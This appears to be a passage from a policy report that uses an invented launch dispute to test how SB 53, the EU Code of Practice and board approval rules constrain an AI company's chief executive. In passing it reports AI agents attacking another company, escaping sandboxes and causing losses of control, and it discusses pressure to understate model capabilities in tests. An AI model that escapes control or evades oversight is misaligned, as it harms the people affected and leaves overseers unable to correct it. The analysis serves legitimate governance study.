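Before 8 February, only the board could easily stop him. A Delaware board can overrule or dismiss its chief executive regardless of the safety framework, but neither the Code nor SB 53 requires anyone to tell the directors about the dispute in time to act. If the head of safety used the internal channel, her report might not reach them until seven weeks after the launch. She could instead write to them directly, and SB 53's whistleblower rules would probably protect her.

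She could also warn California's Attorney General or the AI Office, but neither is likely to act within a week. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the Attorney General announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

As a compromise, the company could offer the model to established laboratories on 8 February and to everyone else once the filter was ready, since the Code lists limiting access to vetted users as one kind of safeguard. Directors reluctant to overrule the chief executive outright might find this easier to propose.

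### If a board committee must approve

Now suppose the framework requires the board's safety committee to approve releases. GovAI's comment on Anthropic's policy suggests that a company could require "board sign-off before deploying models above a certain capability level", which GovAI thinks would burden the company relatively little and meaningfully improve accountability. In this case, such a rule might achieve nothing. If only third-tier models need the committee's approval, and the chief executive decides that this model is in the second tier, he never has to ask the committee. The rule is much stronger if it covers every new model, or if the head of safety decides the tier.

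If the rule covers every new model, the committee has the right to hear from both of them and stop the release before 8 February. The company chose to create that right. Neither the Code nor SB 53 gave it to the committee, but both now support it. If the chief executive went ahead without the committee, the company would breach both the Code and SB 53.

The company would also have to admit in its Model Report and its transparency report that it had skipped the committee, or risk misleading the AI Office and the public.

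An engineer can still put a model online if the chief executive orders it, but a clear approval rule strengthens the position of an engineer who refuses. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would violate a state statute. Launching a model without the committee's approval would violate SB 53, because it would break the framework that the statute makes binding. A California appeals court has held that the activity must actually be unlawful, so a reasonable suspicion isn't enough. An engineer who refused the same order at a company whose chief executive had the final say would therefore be in a much weaker position, because the release might well be lawful.

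The committee might approve the release. If its members read the findings, questioned the head of safety and sided with the chief executive, company law would almost certainly protect their decision. If they refused and the chief executive held most of the votes, he could try to replace them.

The chief executive might also try to avoid calling it a release. Under the California Legislature's definition, a company does not "deploy" a model when it gives outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate it. If the framework uses the same definition, he could send the model to "testers" without the committee's approval. He could plausibly describe 20 security researchers that way, but hardly 200,000 paying customers.

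### If the chief executive changes the framework first

On Thursday 4 February, the chief executive has the framework amended so that a model reaches the third tier only if volunteers using it succeed in a real laboratory. The company has never tested this, so the model is now in the second tier, and the launch goes ahead on Monday.

Whether the chief executive can remove the committee's power over releases on his own depends on the company's rules for amending the framework. If the committee must approve amendments, he needs its consent, and an amendment without it would breach the existing framework. If he can approve amendments himself, the committee keeps its power only until he decides to remove it. A company that wants its release rule to survive a dispute therefore has to protect its amendment rule too.

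SB 53 allows the change. It sets no standard for how strict a threshold must be, and the company has until 6 March, 26 days after the launch, to publish the new framework with a justification. The ban on misleading statements could require the company to disclose the change sooner. If its website still showed the old framework at launch on 8 February, the company would be wise to disclose that day that it had changed the threshold on 4 February.

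Some of the strictest critics of OpenAI's conduct accept that a company may change its framework openly. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 lets a company adopt a voluntary plan of its choice, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained in a post that Nolan quotes that OpenAI would not admit it had failed to follow its plan "or update it before the release". He implied that an update would have been legitimate.

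The Code is more demanding because the company must justify its new tiers, and it would struggle to explain why it had loosened a threshold three days after a model crossed it. But the company need not send the AI Office the changelog until 11 February, when customers would already have had the model for three days.

If the Code's two-week deadline for confirming a framework also applies to amended versions, the company could not launch before 18 February, and the AI Office would have the changelog a week before launch. The Office could then object, but the company would not have to wait for an answer. The chief executive would still release the model 32 days earlier than the head of safety advised. The Commission could strengthen the rule by issuing guidance that the deadline covers amendments.

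### The argument that the rules ratify

Companies write their own thresholds, choose who approves a release and may change both. Johnston called the possible violation embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI's Chris Lehane complains that laboratories largely set their own rules.

Others reach a similar view from the history of the laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the most ambitious state bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. Karnofsky noticed in policy discussions that it is much easier to require something by law if companies already do it.

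Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for not requiring approval before release. It argues that this leaves room for experiment while the field lacks agreed standards on dangerous behaviour, and that disclosures under the law will help lawmakers write better rules. On this view, the law deliberately leaves a chief executive free to disagree with a test. Learning from what happens next is reasonable for harms that a company or a state can repair, but much less so for a model that might help start an epidemic.

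The argument describes SB 53 accurately when the chief executive has the final say or can amend the framework alone. In both cases he can release the model on 8 February, probably lawfully, as long as he is honest about it. The argument is less accurate about the Code, which requires even a chief executive with the final say to apply a safety margin and justify the result. If a committee must approve releases, ratification works against the chief executive, because the law supports a division of power that he might want to escape.

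ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so California will have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the law, as conceding that it "does a little, not enough". Later events support ARI's argument. Xinhua reports that, according to California's lawsuit, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to the state.

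In the invented case, California might never learn that the head of safety had objected unless she or a colleague reported it. A skipped committee vote would be easier to discover, but only if someone checked. Calvin told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, could have started work on mandatory audits and required companies to take further measures against loss of control. A yearly audit would probably have come too late to stop the February launch, though it could have found that the committee never voted.

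OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but argued in August 2026 that the law should go further. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. Even if OpenAI is acting out of self-interest, it could still be right that the law is too weak.

### The argument that the rules constrain

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said it makes companies' voluntary safety commitments legally enforceable, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. Anthropic, which supported the bill, made a similar point in December 2025, writing that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", according to Wu (2025) in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*.

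This is clearly right about the company with the committee. Before 2026, a chief executive who ignored a published approval rule would have faced mainly embarrassment. Now the company breaks the law if he does so. But if the framework gives him the final say, the state has little to enforce. If he amends the framework first, he can abandon the old threshold fairly quietly until 6 March, unless the ban on misleading statements requires him to disclose the change at launch.

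That ban applies however the company divides power, but a general promise is much harder to use against a chief executive than a false statement about a test. Lehane writes that OpenAI will slow or stop development or deployment, as its Preparedness Framework requires, when going ahead would pose an "unacceptable safety risk". If the invented company had made such a promise, its chief executive could answer that he had not found the risk unacceptable, so the promise would limit him only if someone else decided what was unacceptable.

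Another argument is that people behave differently when they must explain themselves to experts. Samadi (2026) argues in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* that OpenAI's framework turns judgement into "an accountable decision point, even as discretion remains". The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected it to give the AI Office "unique information" about companies' procedures and results.

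Karnofsky says that after Anthropic published a report on its safeguards, staff who discussed weakening one often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. He thought this discouraged changes that increased risk but did not make them impossible. He helped write that report and designs such policies for a living, so he may overestimate their effect, but he was describing decisions he had seen people make.

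The same pressure might affect the chief executive in the first week of February. He has to approve a written argument that the risks are acceptable, knowing that specialists will later compare it with the test data. He may prefer to wait if his interpretation of the data is weak, but he will sign if he is confident or in a hurry. The pressure also depends on whether anyone competent reads the report soon. The Code's chairs warned that the AI Office needed many more skilled people and supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

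Delaware's courts have also made it risky for directors to ignore a warning that the company is breaking the law. If the committee must approve the release, its members will know about the head of safety's objection before they vote. At the other two companies, the directors might honestly know nothing about it until the end of March. They would then have to respond to any breach, but customers would already be using the model, and the directors would be deciding whether to withdraw it.

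### Do the rules reward vague frameworks?

A middle view is that the rules hold a chief executive to the company's own past choices. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described SB 53 in roughly this way before it passed, saying that companies would have to publish safety policies, as most already did, and then follow them. A company can decide calmly in advance how much risk it will accept, and the law makes it harder for a chief executive to ignore that decision in the week of a launch.

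This view explains the three outcomes better than either of the others, if we add that a past choice binds the company only until someone with the authority to do so changes it. Awkwardly, it also makes compliance depend on how specific a company's promises are. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models with equally leaky filters. One has promised in its framework that a filter will stop 99% of attacks, and the other has promised "safeguards that leadership considers appropriate". The first has broken SB 53 and the second probably has not. A lawyer who compared them would advise the first to rewrite its framework before releasing its next model.

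Precise rules can also distort test results. Under its old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could have required very costly safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. In the invented case, a head of safety who knew that a third-tier result meant a six-week delay might feel the same pressure before she wrote her report. A distorted result would be worse than a vague rule, because it would mislead the board and the AI Office as well as the public.

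Karnofsky concludes that binding commitments are harder to get right than he once thought, and that policies which look "frustratingly vague" can have a large effect in the right setting. He has a point about technical targets, since nobody knows exactly which safeguards a model released two years from now will need. His reasoning applies much less to rules about who decides. A requirement that a committee vote on every release won't become obsolete as models improve, and a company can't satisfy it with test results.

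The Code limits vagueness better than SB 53 does, because it requires measurable tiers for the main risks and the AI Office sees the full text. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, but that rule applies to the statute, not to the company's own wording. New York's requirement for detail and Illinois's requirement for audits may help once they take effect.

Unclear wording reduces a company's legal risk but does not remove it. When OpenAI called part of its framework ambiguous, Calvin replied that after reading the documents, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me", and a judge might agree with him.

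### Have frameworks become vaguer since they became enforceable?

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. By July, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The timing fits the theory that companies retreat from precise promises once a state can enforce them, but intense competition also gave these companies a reason to drop promises to pause.

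Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, but there is evidence that SB 53 was not the cause. Karnofsky wrote that he had been pressing for the change for about a year, so he began before SB 53 became law, and he gave design flaws in the old policy as the main reason. The commitment was also in Anthropic's voluntary policy rather than the framework that SB 53 requires. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticised the company for abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

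The new voluntary policy is less specific in other ways. According to GovAI, earlier versions set out safeguards for two levels beyond the models' current abilities, while version 3.0 does so only for the next level. Anthropic considered the old approach "overly rigid", but it kept its existing safeguards.

On one point, however, Anthropic's compliance framework is firmer than its voluntary policy. Version 3.0 of the voluntary policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, but the compliance framework covers all of them. Anthropic could not drop them from the framework because SB 53 includes them in its definition of catastrophic risk. The law seems to have made Anthropic cover more risks than it would have chosen to.

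OpenAI has been tightening some of its safety rules, mainly in response to its agents' escapes (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Lehane writes that OpenAI introduced a requirement to test whether its Astra model behaves as its developers intend (an alignment evaluation) before using it more widely inside the company. If OpenAI puts that requirement in its legal framework, California can penalise the company for skipping the test. Executives can drop the requirement with much less risk if it stays in a blog post or an internal policy.

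The best evidence that enforceability encourages vagueness is how both companies have divided their promises between voluntary policies and legal documents. Each company describes in its voluntary policy who decides on a release, but OpenAI's public legal document doesn't name anyone who must approve one. Two companies are a small sample, and their lawyers might have separated the documents anyway to keep legal duties apart from broader ambitions. But a lawyer who wanted to leave the chief executive free to overrule the head of safety would have divided the promises in much the same way.
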